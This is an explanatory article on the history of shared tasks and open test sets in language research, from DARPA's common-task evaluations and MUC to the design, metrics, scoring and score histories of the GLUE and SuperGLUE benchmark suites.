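# Shared Tasks and Open Test Sets in Language Research: GLUE, SuperGLUE and the Case of Restricted Data

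## What are shared tasks and open test sets, and why did language research adopt them?

Language technology covers programs that translate, transcribe speech, search text, answer questions or correct grammar. Researchers compare these programs largely through public tests. Someone publishes a task, a set of examples and a scoring rule. Other groups then build systems to attempt the task, and their scores determine the ranking.

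A shared task is a time-limited research competition in which all teams get the same task, data and scoring rule, and then publish their methods. A benchmark also sets a task, data and scoring rule, but it has no closing date, so a group can try it years after it appeared. A benchmark suite combines several benchmarks, usually with one overall score. The best-known suites for English are GLUE (2018) and SuperGLUE (2019). They test natural language understanding (NLU), which is how well a system can work out what a text means, for instance whether one sentence follows from another.

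Language research began before evaluation was common practice. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that evaluation "was not a thing" when Church was a graduate student in the late 1970s. It became common mostly because of American research funding, and that history is easier to follow once the parts of a test are clear.

### One submission, from download to ranking

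A team that wants a place in the GLUE ranking might start with Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), one of its nine tasks. Each example is a pair of short texts, and the system must decide whether the first implies the second. The first might be "The firm moved its head office from Paris to Lyon last spring" and the second "The firm has its head office in Lyon". The correct answer is called the label, and here it is "entailment".

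The team downloads three files. The system learns from the training set, which holds about 2,500 labeled pairs. The team uses the development set, which is also labeled, to compare versions of the system and decide how long to train, which settings to keep and which ideas to drop. Because the team keeps the version that does best on the development set, its score there tends to overstate how well it works. The team therefore uses the third file, the test set, only for the final measurement. For RTE, the test set has about 3,000 pairs and comes without labels.

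A system's scores on the development set and the test set can differ widely. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) reports both scores for its own trial systems. One of these systems scored 44.1 on the development set and 35.0 on the test set when judging whether a string of words is a grammatical English sentence. On this scale, 0 is the level of uninformed guessing and 100 is perfect.

Next the team runs its finished system on the test pairs and saves the answers in a plain text file. In the instructions for bgGLUE, a Bulgarian suite on the same plan, the file has one line per example, with an identification number and the predicted label. The team does the same for the other tasks and uploads everything to the GLUE website. A script there compares the answers with the labels, calculates a score for each task and averages the scores. The public leaderboard ranks submitted systems by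 this average. The site accepts two submissions a day from each user, because with unlimited submissions a team could tune its system to the test by trial and error.

Organizers usually also publish baselines, the scores of simple or existing systems, so that newcomers know what counts as a good score. On RTE, random guessing gets about half the pairs right. The baselines in the GLUE paper were between 50 and 60 percent on this task, so 70 percent would have been a notable result in 2018.

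### How open is an open test set?

Tests differ in how much of the test set outsiders can see, and three arrangements are common.

In the most open arrangement, both inputs and answers are public. Anyone can score a system themselves, so the organizers don't need a server or submission rules. But they can't stop a team from tuning its system to the answers, whether deliberately or through carelessness.

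In the middle arrangement, anyone may download the test questions, but only the organizers hold the correct answers, and they score what others submit. A team could still read the questions and answer them by hand, but it can check its answers only through the organizers.

At the closed end, the organizers make nothing public, not even the inputs, so they must either run every system themselves or find another controlled way to run systems on the data.

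GLUE belongs to the middle arrangement. A test set is open when anyone may download its inputs without applying, whether or not the answers are public. GLUE's answers were not all equally secret. Wang and colleagues built the suite from existing datasets, and they could promise for only four of the nine tasks that nobody had ever published the test answers in any form. They had obtained those answers privately from the people who made the data. For the other tasks, including RTE, a determined team could perhaps have found some answers in older releases.

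A test set can also become more open over time. The organizers of WASSA-2017, a shared task on the intensity of emotion in text, allowed each team one official submission and promised to release the answers soon after the evaluation period. The test was therefore due to move from the middle arrangement to the most open one, and the organizers encouraged teams to score further variants of their systems themselves once they had the answers.

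### From Pierce's attacks to measured competition

In the 1960s, American research on machine translation and speech recognition had money but no agreed way to show progress. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's 2010 obituary of a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, describes how this nearly ended both fields. John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor, was their critic. He chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee whose 1966 report, usually called the ALPAC report, persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. The report recommended basic research in computational linguistics instead, but this recommendation is less well remembered.

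Three years later Pierce, this time writing alone, criticized speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote that glamour and deceit blinded both those who took the funds and those who gave them. He also objected to the field's methods. The typical researcher, he argued, built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything definite from it: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." According to Liberman, the letter did even more damage than the report. For a decade or so, most American groups either kept to very limited problems, such as recognizing isolated words from a small vocabulary, or stayed out of speech recognition altogether.

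Jelinek's group at IBM was the exception. From 1972 it compared algorithms on fixed training and test data, using a score that a computer could calculate. This answered Pierce's complaint, because each comparison was now an experiment. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. He adopted the group's method and added competition between research groups on the same test. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, argues that no other kind of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

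In *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, Liberman (2018) describes how a DARPA "common task" worked. The organizers first published a detailed task definition and evaluation plan, which they had worked out with the researchers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a neutral party, wrote the scoring software and released it at the start. The organizers released training and development data at the same time but held back the test data for periodic evaluations. When the results came in, every participant had to explain its methods to the sponsor and to its rivals. Sceptics of Pierce's school objected that measuring things would not turn water into gasoline, and researchers complained that constant tests put them back in first grade.

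Text researchers wanted the same thing within a few years. Prange, one of the government planners, recalls in *Evaluation Driven Research* (1996) that they looked "with envy" at the focus and staying power of the speech programme. In 1989 they began to plan TIPSTER, a programme for text modelled on it. Besides a dataset and a score, their requirements included a budget for several years, full funding for a core of research groups, regular workshops, and tasks that were too hard to solve easily but feasible enough that good teams would try.

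Two series of evaluations applied the method to text. The Text Retrieval Conferences (TREC) tested search. Given a request and a large collection of documents, a system had to return the relevant ones, ideally near the top of its list. The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), which began in 1987 with Navy messages, tested information extraction, which means converting running text into database records.

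### A MUC task worked through

For the third MUC, in 1991, systems read news reports about terrorism in Central and South America and filled in a form with 18 slots for each incident. Grishman and Sundheim reproduce one report and its answer key in *Design of the MUC-6 Evaluation*. The report, from Bogotá on 3 April 1990, says that three heavily armed men forced Senator Federico Estrada Vélez out of his car in Medellín and into another. A group called the Extraditables later claimed responsibility for the kidnapping by telephone. The report's last paragraph adds that the senator had recently rejected talks between the government and drug traffickers.

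Ten slots in the answer key describe the event. One more holds a form number, and the other seven are blank or do not apply to this kidnapping. The right-hand column below shows what an imaginary, middling system might have produced.

| Slot | Answer key | Imaginary system |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 April 1990 | 3 April 1990 |
| Type of incident | kidnapping | kidnapping |
| Category | terrorist act | terrorist act |
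| Perpetrators (individuals) | three heavily armed men | left blank |
| Perpetrators (organization) | the Extraditables | drug traffickers |
| Confidence about the perpetrators | claimed or admitted | left blank |
| Victim | Federico Estrada Vélez | Federico Estrada Vélez |
| Number of victims | 1 | 2 |
| Type of victim | government official | government official |
| Place | Medellín, Colombia | Medellín, Colombia |

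A typical error is counting the wrong number of victims. The report first names the senator and then refers to "the Antioquia Department Liberal Party leader", and a system that doesn't link both to the same person counts two victims.

MUC scored such output with two measures. Recall is the number of correct slots divided by the number of filled slots in the key, here 6/10, or 60 percent. Precision is the number of correct slots divided by the number the system filled, here 6/8, or 75 percent. Guessing more freely tends to raise recall but lower precision, so evaluators often combine the two in the F-measure, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 67 percent for this system.

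The organizers soon made the forms much harder. By the fifth MUC, in 1993, one task had 47 slots across 11 linked types of record. Most teams spent six months on the work, and the best system reached 57 percent recall and 64 percent precision. Grishman and Sundheim report doubts that many applications could justify that much labour, and a worry that systems were drifting towards shallow pattern matching. The sixth MUC, in 1995, therefore added smaller, more widely useful tasks. One was named entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, organizations and places, along with dates and sums of money.

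On that task the top system did about as well as people. Sundheim, in *Overview of Results of the MUC-6 Evaluation*, reports an F-measure of 96.42 for the system and 96.68 for one human annotator scored against another. Sundheim cautions that the test had only 30 articles, all from the *Wall Street Journal* and biased towards financial news. When the system's makers ran it on the same articles in capital letters, its score fell by nearly ten points.

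The sixth MUC also shows that a system can score lower on unseen articles than on those used to develop it. Grishman (2025), in *MUCking In, or Fifty Years in Information Extraction*, describes how the New York University team tuned its name finder on practice articles until it reached 90 percent recall and 94 percent precision. On the test articles, recall was 86 percent and precision was 90 percent. To keep those articles unseen, the organizers had made every site promise not to seek out *Wall Street Journal* articles from an 18-month period once the training phase had begun.

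The RTE challenges continued the pattern from the mid-2000s, with an almost annual competition on whether one text implies another. Wang and colleagues merged the data from four of these challenges into GLUE's RTE task, described above, so a series of shared tasks became part of a benchmark that the field later used. They left out the fourth challenge in the series because its data were not publicly available.

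### Why did the method work?

Liberman gives the fullest explanation in a 2011 symposium abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011). He says that the common task began as a way to guard against fraud, but turned out to have more important benefits because it lowered the barriers to entry and sped up communication between scientists.

With a fixed test, a public scoring program and a neutral scorer, research groups could no longer rely on impressive demonstrations, and sponsors could follow progress from year to year. In his obituary of Jelinek, Liberman argues that this kept the research funded through decades in which the technology had no great commercial success.

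Shared tasks made the field easier to enter by giving newcomers a well-defined problem and the data needed to work on it. A small university group could begin without first collecting and annotating a thousand news reports. According to Liberman, taking part became so valuable that many groups joined without any funding. The MUC series drew 59 sites over its seven conferences.

Researchers exchanged methods faster partly because they had to explain them and partly because common scoring showed which ones deserved study. New York University's team, for example, had always begun with a full grammatical analysis of each sentence. Before the sixth MUC, it studied a pattern-matching system that another group had built for the fifth, judged its own approach too slow, and rebuilt its system in a few weeks to work like the other group's. The scoring software was also public and automatic, so laboratories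 could test their own work. Liberman says that researchers who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour. Most progress then came as a long series of small gains, in which a one percent improvement was worth celebrating.

This account is plausible, and it comes from people who were there. But Liberman has an interest in the matter, because he works at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies data for such evaluations. The effect of common tasks is also hard to measure, because no comparable field went without them over the same years. According to a summary by AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, of a later history by Liberman and Wayne, DARPA's advances came from a combination of clear quantitative goals, strong funding over many years and the common task method, at a time when datasets and computing power were growing fast.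 The history gives good reason to think that common tasks helped, but it doesn't show how much they would have achieved without the funding.

### What the scores leave out

Karen Spärck Jones, a Cambridge pioneer of information retrieval, accepted that the evaluations had improved the technology but doubted what people inferred from them. In *Automatic language and information processing* (2001), she argues that DARPA-style tests are a far more limited guide to real use than people claim or assume. Such a test scores a core task in isolation from its setting. Users work with the system in that setting, and which errors matter depends on their purpose.

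In her example from search, someone wants documents on modern laser printing. A general article on lasers has a paragraph on printing, and a general article on printing has a very similar paragraph on lasers. One system ranks the lasers article fifth and the printing article tenth, and a second system swaps them. Both articles count as relevant, so the two systems get the same score. But a reader who has seen the first article needs little from the second, and what they still want to know depends on which one came first.

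She is more critical of MUC, because nobody had said what the filled forms were for. If nationalists kidnap an ambassador and cite the misdeeds of the ambassador's country, the reason for the incident could be recorded as the victim's nationality, prominence or official role. Without a stated use, there is no basis for choosing one of these for the answer key, or for deciding how strict the scoring should be. A service that alerts human analysts can tolerate a loosely identified company, but the same looseness could do harm in a formal database.

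Even in speech recognition, where the correct answer is fairly clear, Spärck Jones questioned whether fewer wrong words always help. Someone who searches an archive of recordings can listen to the original, and a traveller can repeat a request that an enquiry system gets wrong. She wanted evaluators to keep the common tests for developing core technology and add studies with real users, which she admitted would be harder and more expensive.

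Prange had seen a related danger from inside the programme and illustrated it with the joke about the man who looks for his watch under a street lamp because the light is better there. Researchers will work on whatever the organizers measure, so a badly chosen measure can direct a whole field to the wrong problem.

All of this is consistent with Liberman's argument, which is about how a research community starts making progress. A common task can speed up work on a problem even if it provides little evidence of how useful the resulting systems are. Anyone who wants to copy the method needs to decide whether the aim is to speed up research or to measure usefulness.

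### The claim about learner texts

A learner corpus is a collection of texts or speech by people learning a language, often with corrections and information about the learners. SweLL, for example, contains about 680 essays by adult learners of Swedish. The project has corrected 502 of them and classified each of the 29,285 corrections.

The makers of such collections want language technologists to use them. In *DaLAJ*, Volodina, Mohammed and Klezl (2021) argue that the most effective way to stimulate research in language technology is to organize shared tasks or to give access to test and evaluation data "without any extra administration". They cite GLUE and SuperGLUE as examples and suggest that researchers of learner language would benefit from a similar multilingual benchmark. But they think scholars who study a few essays closely can mostly tolerate the application procedure that European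 privacy law imposes on SweLL.

Volodina and colleagues state this as a conviction in a discussion of data access and offer no measurements to support it. The claim also combines two proposals, shared tasks and open data, that have separate histories. DARPA's record supports shared tasks, and those involved a good deal of administration. MUC sites had to enter the evaluation, promise to avoid certain newspapers and keep each other's scores confidential, and the sponsors paid a core of them to take part. The case for data that anyone can download without asking rests much more on GLUE and SuperGLUE. GLUE could release its inputs and hide only the answers because the inputs, sentences from sources such as movie reviews, news and Wikipedia, were harmless to publish. In a learner corpus, the inputs are the learners' own writing, which is the part the law protects.

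## How do GLUE and SuperGLUE work?

GLUE combines nine existing datasets, some of them converted to a common format, and uses one website to score results on all of them. SuperGLUE uses the same design with eight tasks, most of which are harder and were not in GLUE.

### GLUE's nine tasks

In every GLUE task, the system reads one sentence or a pair of sentences and chooses a label, except in one task, where it gives a number. Wang and colleagues set no other conditions on how a system works. An earlier collection, SentEval, tested only methods that turn each sentence separately into a list of numbers, which excluded systems that compare two sentences word by word.

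The sizes below are those of the files on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models.

| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | Test examples | Metric | Source of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability) | Is this a grammatical English sentence? | 8,551 | 1,063 | Matthews correlation | Books and articles on linguistics |
| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Is the sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | 1,821 | Accuracy | Movie reviews |
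| MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) | Do two sentences mean the same? | 3,668 | 1,725 | Accuracy and F1 | Online news |
| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 363,846 | 390,965 | Accuracy and F1 | The question-and-answer site Quora |
| STS-B (Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark) | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 5,749 | 1,379 | Pearson and Spearman correlation | Mainly headlines and captions |
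| MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) | Does the first text imply the second, contradict it, or neither? | 392,702 | 19,643 | Accuracy | Ten kinds of text, including speech, fiction and government reports |
| QNLI (Question-answering NLI) | Does this sentence answer this question? | 104,743 | 5,463 | Accuracy | Wikipedia |
| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Does the first text imply the second? | 2,490 | 3,000 | Accuracy | News and Wikipedia |
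| WNLI (Winograd NLI) | Does a sentence still hold when a noun replaces its pronoun? | 635 | 146 | Accuracy | Fiction books (test set) |

The Hugging Face discussion thread *Incorrect test set labels for RTE and CoLA datasets via load_dataset* includes an RTE training pair. The first text is "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet", the second is "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq", and the correct label is "not entailment". A system that only counted shared words would get this pair wrong, because the two texts share almost all their words.

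CoLA uses single sentences. In an invented example, "The child seems to be sleeping" should be labeled "acceptable" and "The child seems sleeping" should be labeled "unacceptable".

Wang and colleagues adapted WNLI from the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a system must work out which noun an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Take the invented sentence "The bottle didn't fit in the bag because it was too tall". WNLI turns this into two examples. In one, the system must say whether the sentence implies "The bottle was too tall" (it does), and in the other whether it implies "The bag was too tall" (it doesn't). Grammar alone doesn't determine the answer, so the system needs to know something about bottles and bags. Wang and colleagues warn that, because the website scores each example separately, a WNLI score does not correspond in any fixed way to a score on the original challenge.

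QNLI went through a similar conversion. In the dataset it comes from, a system had to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph. Wang and colleagues paired each question with single sentences from the paragraph. In half of the cases they kept, the sentence most similar to the question did not contain the answer. In the other half it did, but a distracting sentence was almost as similar.

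The training sets deliberately range from 635 examples to nearly 400,000. A team may train a separate model for each task, but a model trained on only 635 examples will probably not learn much. Wang and colleagues wanted to encourage systems that carry over what they learn from one task to another, and they expected the tasks with little training data to favour such systems.

### Why the metrics differ

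Accuracy, the percentage of correct answers, works well when the labels are about equally common. In QQP only 37 percent of the question pairs are equivalent, so a system that always answers "no" reaches 63 percent accuracy. But its F1 (the F-measure described earlier for MUC) is zero, because it finds no equivalent pairs.

CoLA uses the Matthews correlation for the same reason. Suppose that 70 of 100 strings of words are grammatical. A system that accepts all of them is 70 percent accurate and has learned nothing. A second system accepts 80 strings, 62 of them rightly, and rejects 20, 12 of them rightly. Its accuracy is 74 percent, which looks barely better. With *a* strings rightly accepted, *b* wrongly accepted, *c* wrongly rejected and *d* rightly rejected, the Matthews correlation is

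(*a* × *d* − *b* × *c*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)).

For the second system this is (62 × 12 − 18 × 8) / √(80 × 70 × 30 × 20), or about 0.33. The system that accepts everything gets 0 by convention. GLUE multiplies these values by 100, so the two systems would score 33 and 0.

In STS-B, systems predict a number instead of a label. The Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between a system's numbers and the human ratings is to a straight line, while the Spearman correlation compares only how they rank the pairs.

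### Which answers had stayed secret?

Nobody had ever published the test answers for four of GLUE's tasks, CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI. These four contain about 97 percent of GLUE's test examples, mostly because QQP has 390,965. But every task counts equally towards the overall score, so they determine only four ninths of it. The other five ninths depend on SST-2, MRPC, STS-B, QNLI and RTE, whose answers had been public in some form.

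In the Hugging Face thread, the maintainers explain that their copy of GLUE replaces the hidden test labels with −1, and a user then asks why the MRPC test labels are public. A team that adds an older release of the same dataset to its training material could train on the test answers by accident, and readers of the leaderboard could not tell. The scores on these five tasks therefore depend partly on trust that teams have not trained on the answers. That was less of a problem for researchers who mainly wanted to compare methods than it would be for, say, an examination board.

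### GLUE's overall score and baselines

Once a team has uploaded its predictions for all nine tasks, the website ranks the system by its macro-average, which gives every task the same weight regardless of size. If a task has two metrics, the website averages those first.

Wang and colleagues built GLUE's baselines with the methods of 2018. The simplest one they trained was a neural network that reads each sentence in both directions and summarizes it as a list of numbers. For a sentence pair, a second, smaller network receives the two lists, their difference and their product, and picks the label. Wang and colleagues then tried several additions, including attention, which lets the network compare the two sentences word by word, and ELMo, a set of word representations from a model already trained on a large amount of unlabeled text. They trained each version both separately for each task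 and on all nine tasks together.

The best GLUE baseline used attention, ELMo and joint training, and scored 70.0. The best baseline with separate training scored 66.5. A much cruder method, which averages the representations of the words in a sentence and ignores their order, still scored 58.9, so systems could get a large part of the GLUE score without using word order.

On WNLI, no baseline beat always giving the most common answer, which is right 65.1 percent of the time, so Wang and colleagues reported 65.1 as the score for every baseline. The way the data was split made this task especially hard. Many training sentences reappear in the development set with a different second sentence and the opposite label, so a system that memorizes the training set does worse than chance. One baseline got only 9.9 percent of the development examples right.

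### GLUE's diagnostic set

An average score doesn't show what a system gets wrong, so Wang and colleagues wrote one new dataset to help show this. Teams must submit predictions on it along with those for the other datasets, but the results don't count towards the overall score.

The diagnostic set has 550 sentence pairs. Wang and colleagues based 400 of them on news, Reddit, Wikipedia and research papers, and made up the other 150. Each pair appears in both directions, which gives about 1,100 examples (the released file has 1,104). Teams use the classifier they trained for MNLI to label whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

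Whether one sentence implies the other can depend on the direction. "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" does not imply "I have never seen a hummingbird", because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight. The reverse holds, because someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen a stationary one. Each pair has tags for the knowledge it requires, and this one tests double negation. In another pair from Wang and colleagues, Musk offers "his personal Tesla roadster" in the first sentence and "his personal car" in the second, which tests for the knowledge that a Tesla roadster is a car.

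The scale is a version of the Matthews correlation for three labels, again multiplied by 100. Six language technology researchers who labeled a sample of 50 pairs averaged 80. The best baseline scored 28, but its scores varied widely by tag. It scored 85 on sentences with words like "all" and "every", where spotting the word is often enough. It scored −26 on restrictive modifiers, as in "I finished all of my homework due today", which does not imply "I finished all of my homework".

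Wang and colleagues chose these sentences by hand to be revealing, so the set is not a representative sample of English. They recommend using it to compare systems on one phenomenon at a time, not to compare a single system's scores across phenomena.

### How SuperGLUE's makers chose its tasks

By July 2019, the best system on GLUE had passed the estimate of human performance, and there was little left to measure. To find harder tasks, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, issued a public call and received about 30 proposals. They judged them by six criteria:

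- Substance: the task tests whether a system can understand and reason about English text.
- Difficulty: current systems can't do it, but most college-educated English speakers can. This excludes tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as reading medical notes.
- Evaluability: a computer can calculate a score that agrees well with human judgment. Some tasks that involve writing text fail here.
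- Public data: training data are already public, and preferably the test answers are not.
- Format: inputs and outputs are fairly simple, so that teams don't spend their time on a special design for each task.
- License: researchers may use the data and pass them on.

The last criterion alone ruled out several proposals. Wang and colleagues measured how well people and BERT did on the remaining tasks. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It first learns from a large amount of unlabeled text, and researchers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples for a particular task.

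SuperGLUE left out candidate tasks that were too hard for people or too easy for BERT. On PAWS, which asks whether two sentences with nearly the same words also have the same meaning, BERT got 91.9 percent right and the human annotators 84 percent. On a task about whether a search query is a well-formed question, people scored 88.4 percent and BERT 82.3 percent, but that gap was too small for the task to be included.

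BERT trails people by a wide margin on SuperGLUE partly because Wang and colleagues removed the tasks without such a gap. Removing them makes sense for a test meant to leave room for progress, but it makes the size of the gap poor evidence of how BERT compared with people on language tasks in general.

### SuperGLUE's eight tasks

Two of the tasks come from GLUE. RTE is unchanged, and WSC is the Winograd challenge in a new form, without the misleading split. The table lists the sizes of the files distributed with TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software.

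| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | Test examples | Metric | Source of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (Boolean Questions) | Is the answer to this question yes or no, given a passage? | 9,427 | 3,245 | Accuracy | Google queries and Wikipedia |
| CB (CommitmentBank) | Does the text commit its writer or speaker to a claim, to its opposite, or to neither? | 250 | 250 | Accuracy and F1 | News, fiction and conversation |
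| COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) | Which of two alternatives is the cause or effect? | 400 | 500 | Accuracy | Handwritten sentences on topics from blogs and a photography encyclopedia |
| MultiRC (Multi-Sentence Reading Comprehension) | Which of the suggested answers are right? | 27,243 answers | 9,693 answers | F1 and exact match | Seven kinds of text, including news and fiction |
| ReCoRD (Reading Comprehension with Commonsense Reasoning) | Which name is missing from a statement about an article? | 100,730 | 10,000 | F1 and exact match | CNN and Daily Mail |
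| RTE | Does the first text imply the second? | 2,490 | 3,000 | Accuracy | News and Wikipedia |
| WiC (Word-in-Context) | Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | 5,428 | 1,400 | Accuracy | Dictionaries and word databases |
| WSC (Winograd Schema Challenge) | Does this pronoun refer to this noun? | 554 | 146 | Accuracy | Fiction books (test set) |

The SuperGLUE paper lists 300 examples in the RTE test set, while the GLUE paper lists 3,000. The smaller figure looks like a misprint, because the SuperGLUE paper describes the data as the same as GLUE's, and the SuperGLUE files from both TensorFlow and Hugging Face have 3,000 examples.

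In one COPA item, the system is given the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and must choose whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. The first is correct. In one WiC item, the system must decide whether "board" has the same sense in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows". The correct answer is that the senses differ.

MultiRC uses longer texts. In one, Susan invites five friends to her birthday party. The first can't come because she is sick, and others are unsure or away, but all five turn up on the day. The question is whether the sick friend recovered. No sentence says so, so the reader has to combine her illness with the five arrivals. Three of the five suggested answers are right ("Yes", "Yes, she recovered" and "Yes, she was at Susan's party"), and the system must judge each of the five. A system that judges four of them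 correctly gets some credit under F1, which scores individual answers, but none under exact match, which requires every answer to a question to be judged correctly.

### Rules for SuperGLUE submissions

SuperGLUE keeps GLUE's limit of two submissions a day and adds a limit of six a month. Teams may otherwise train on almost any data, public or private. There are four main exceptions:

- They may use the task datasets only in the versions that SuperGLUE distributes. Other public versions sometimes divide the data differently, so a SuperGLUE test example could turn up in another version's training set.
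- They may not use the unlabeled test data to develop a system. A team may not, for instance, train its model further on the test texts to get it used to their style.
- They may not use the dictionary data from which the makers of WiC derived the answers.
- A system may not share information between test examples.

The bottle and bag example shows the reason for the last rule. If a test set contains both versions of the sentence, a system could compare them and, since only one can be right, pick the likelier one. This is easier than the intended task, which is to judge each example on its own.

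Anyone who lists a paper on the leaderboard must also cite every dataset it uses, including the ones inside SuperGLUE. This credits the people who made the data, who could otherwise go unmentioned if papers cited only the suite. The website cannot enforce all of these rules. The server limits the number of submissions, but it receives only predictions, and nobody can reliably tell from those what a team did with the test texts.

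### The human and BERT baselines

GLUE's original paper estimated human performance only for the diagnostic set, while SuperGLUE has an estimate for every task. Wang and colleagues took the estimates for WiC, MultiRC, RTE and ReCoRD from earlier studies. For the rest, they hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk at an average of $23.75 an hour.

The workers first practised on up to 30 development examples and could check their answers. Those who had done at least five and scored at or above the median went on to the test. For each task, five workers labeled each of 100 randomly chosen test examples (all 146 for WSC), and the majority answer counted. The scores therefore reflect a small panel of selected workers, which probably does better than one ordinary reader would. The samples are also small, so with 89 right out of 100, as on BoolQ, the margin of error is about six points either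 way. Even the perfect score on COPA is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 percent.

For the machine baseline, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task and added as little as possible to it. For a stronger version, BERT++, they first trained BERT on a larger, related dataset for four of the tasks. They used MNLI for BoolQ, CB and RTE, and SWAG, a dataset about what plausibly happens next, for COPA. For the other four tasks, BERT++ is the same as BERT. The extra training raised the RTE score from 71.6 to 79.0.

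SuperGLUE also has two diagnostic sets that don't count toward the overall score. One is the diagnostic set from GLUE, reduced to two labels (entailment or not). BERT++ scored 38 on it and people scored 77. The other, Winogender, tests for gender bias with pairs of examples that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. In an invented example, a system is given "The technician told the customer that she had finished the repair" and must determine whether the technician had finished it. It is then given the same sentence with "he". The gender parity score is the percentage of pairs for which the system gives the same answer both times. BERT++ had a parity score of 99.4, but its accuracy was 51.4 percent, about what guessing would achieve. A system can get perfect parity by giving the same answer to every example, so Wang and colleagues treat a low parity score as evidence of bias but don't treat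 a high one as evidence that a system is unbiased.

### Working out BERT++'s overall score

The overall SuperGLUE score is the average of eight task scores. Three of the tasks have two metrics, and the score for each of those tasks is the average of the two. On CB, for example, BERT++ has an F1 of 84.7 and an accuracy of 90.4, so its score for that task is 87.55.

| Task | BERT++, as reported | BERT++, task score | Human task score |
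|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 79.0 | 79.0 | 89.0 |
| CB | 84.7 and 90.4 | 87.55 | 97.35 |
| COPA | 73.8 | 73.8 | 100.0 |
| MultiRC | 70.0 and 24.1 | 47.05 | 66.85 |
| ReCoRD | 72.0 and 71.3 | 71.65 | 91.5 |
| RTE | 79.0 | 79.0 | 93.6 |
| WiC | 69.5 | 69.5 | 80.0 |
| WSC | 64.3 | 64.3 | 100.0 |
| Average | | 71.5 | 89.8 |

The BERT++ column adds up to 571.85, and dividing by eight gives an average of 71.5. Always choosing the most common answer scores 47.1, so BERT++ covered a little more than half the distance between that baseline and the human estimate. On WSC, BERT++ did no better than always choosing the most common answer, which scores 65.1.

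### What equal weighting does

Wang and colleagues weight the tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. WSC, with 146 test examples, therefore counts as much as ReCoRD, with 10,000. One more correct answer on WSC adds 0.68 points to the task score and 0.086 to the overall score. One more on ReCoRD adds 0.00125 to the overall score, so a team would need about 68 more correct answers there to match one on WSC. The difference is larger in GLUE, where one WNLI pair has the weight of nearly 2,700 question pairs from Quora.

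Small test sets also make the ranking less certain. If the organizers had chosen 146 different sentences of the same kind, BERT++'s score on WSC could easily have been eight points higher or lower, which would move its overall score by one point. A lead of a few tenths of a point on the leaderboard may therefore be due to chance.

The machine learning conference NeurIPS published its reviews of *SuperGLUE* (2019) alongside the paper. One reviewer noted that some people considered the WSC test set too small, and asked whether overlap between tasks would bias the overall score. If two tasks test much the same ability, a system that is good at it gets credit twice. Four of GLUE's nine tasks (MNLI, QNLI, RTE and WNLI) are about whether one text implies another, at least in form. Only two of SuperGLUE's eight tasks are of this kind, so the overlap is smaller.

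Weighting each task by its number of test examples would not solve the problem. QQP would then make up 92 percent of the GLUE score. In SuperGLUE, if each suggested answer in MultiRC counts as an example, ReCoRD and MultiRC would together make up 70 percent of the score, and BERT++'s score would drop from 71.5 to 64.9 with the same predictions.

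## Did GLUE and SuperGLUE speed up research?

Scores on both suites rose quickly. The best systems passed the estimate of human performance on GLUE a little over a year after its release, and on SuperGLUE after about twenty months. It is harder to tell whether the suites caused any of this progress or only measured it.

### The score histories

| Suite | System | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Best original baseline (2018) | 70.0 |
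| | GPT (2018) | 72.8 |
| | BERT (2018) | 80.2 |
| | BigBird (May 2019) | 83.9 |
| | *Human estimate* | *87.1* |
| | XLNet (July 2019) | 88.4 |
| | DeBERTa (January 2021) | 90.8 |
| SuperGLUE | BERT++ (2019) | 71.5 |
| | RoBERTa (2019) | 84.6 |
| | T5 (2019) | 89.3 |
| | *Human estimate* | *89.8* |
| | T5 + Meena (January 2021) | 90.2 |
| | DeBERTa, several models combined (January 2021) | 90.3 |

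GPT is a language model from OpenAI that works on the same principle as BERT. Most of the GLUE scores come from the SuperGLUE paper by Wang and colleagues. The score for BigBird, a version of BERT fine-tuned on several tasks together, comes from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019). The middle SuperGLUE scores come from the slides for *DeBERTa*.

Gains on one very small task, WNLI, probably did a lot to push the leading GLUE score past the human estimate. In May 2019 no system on the leaderboard had beaten the WNLI baseline of 65.1 percent. By July several groups had used rules of thumb to produce extra training examples, and the best accuracy was 90.4 percent. WNLI counts for a ninth of the GLUE score, so that improvement adds 2.8 points. The leading score rose by 4.5 points between May and July. If XLNet gained the full 2.8 points from WNLI, it would have scored about 85.6 without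 them, below the human estimate.

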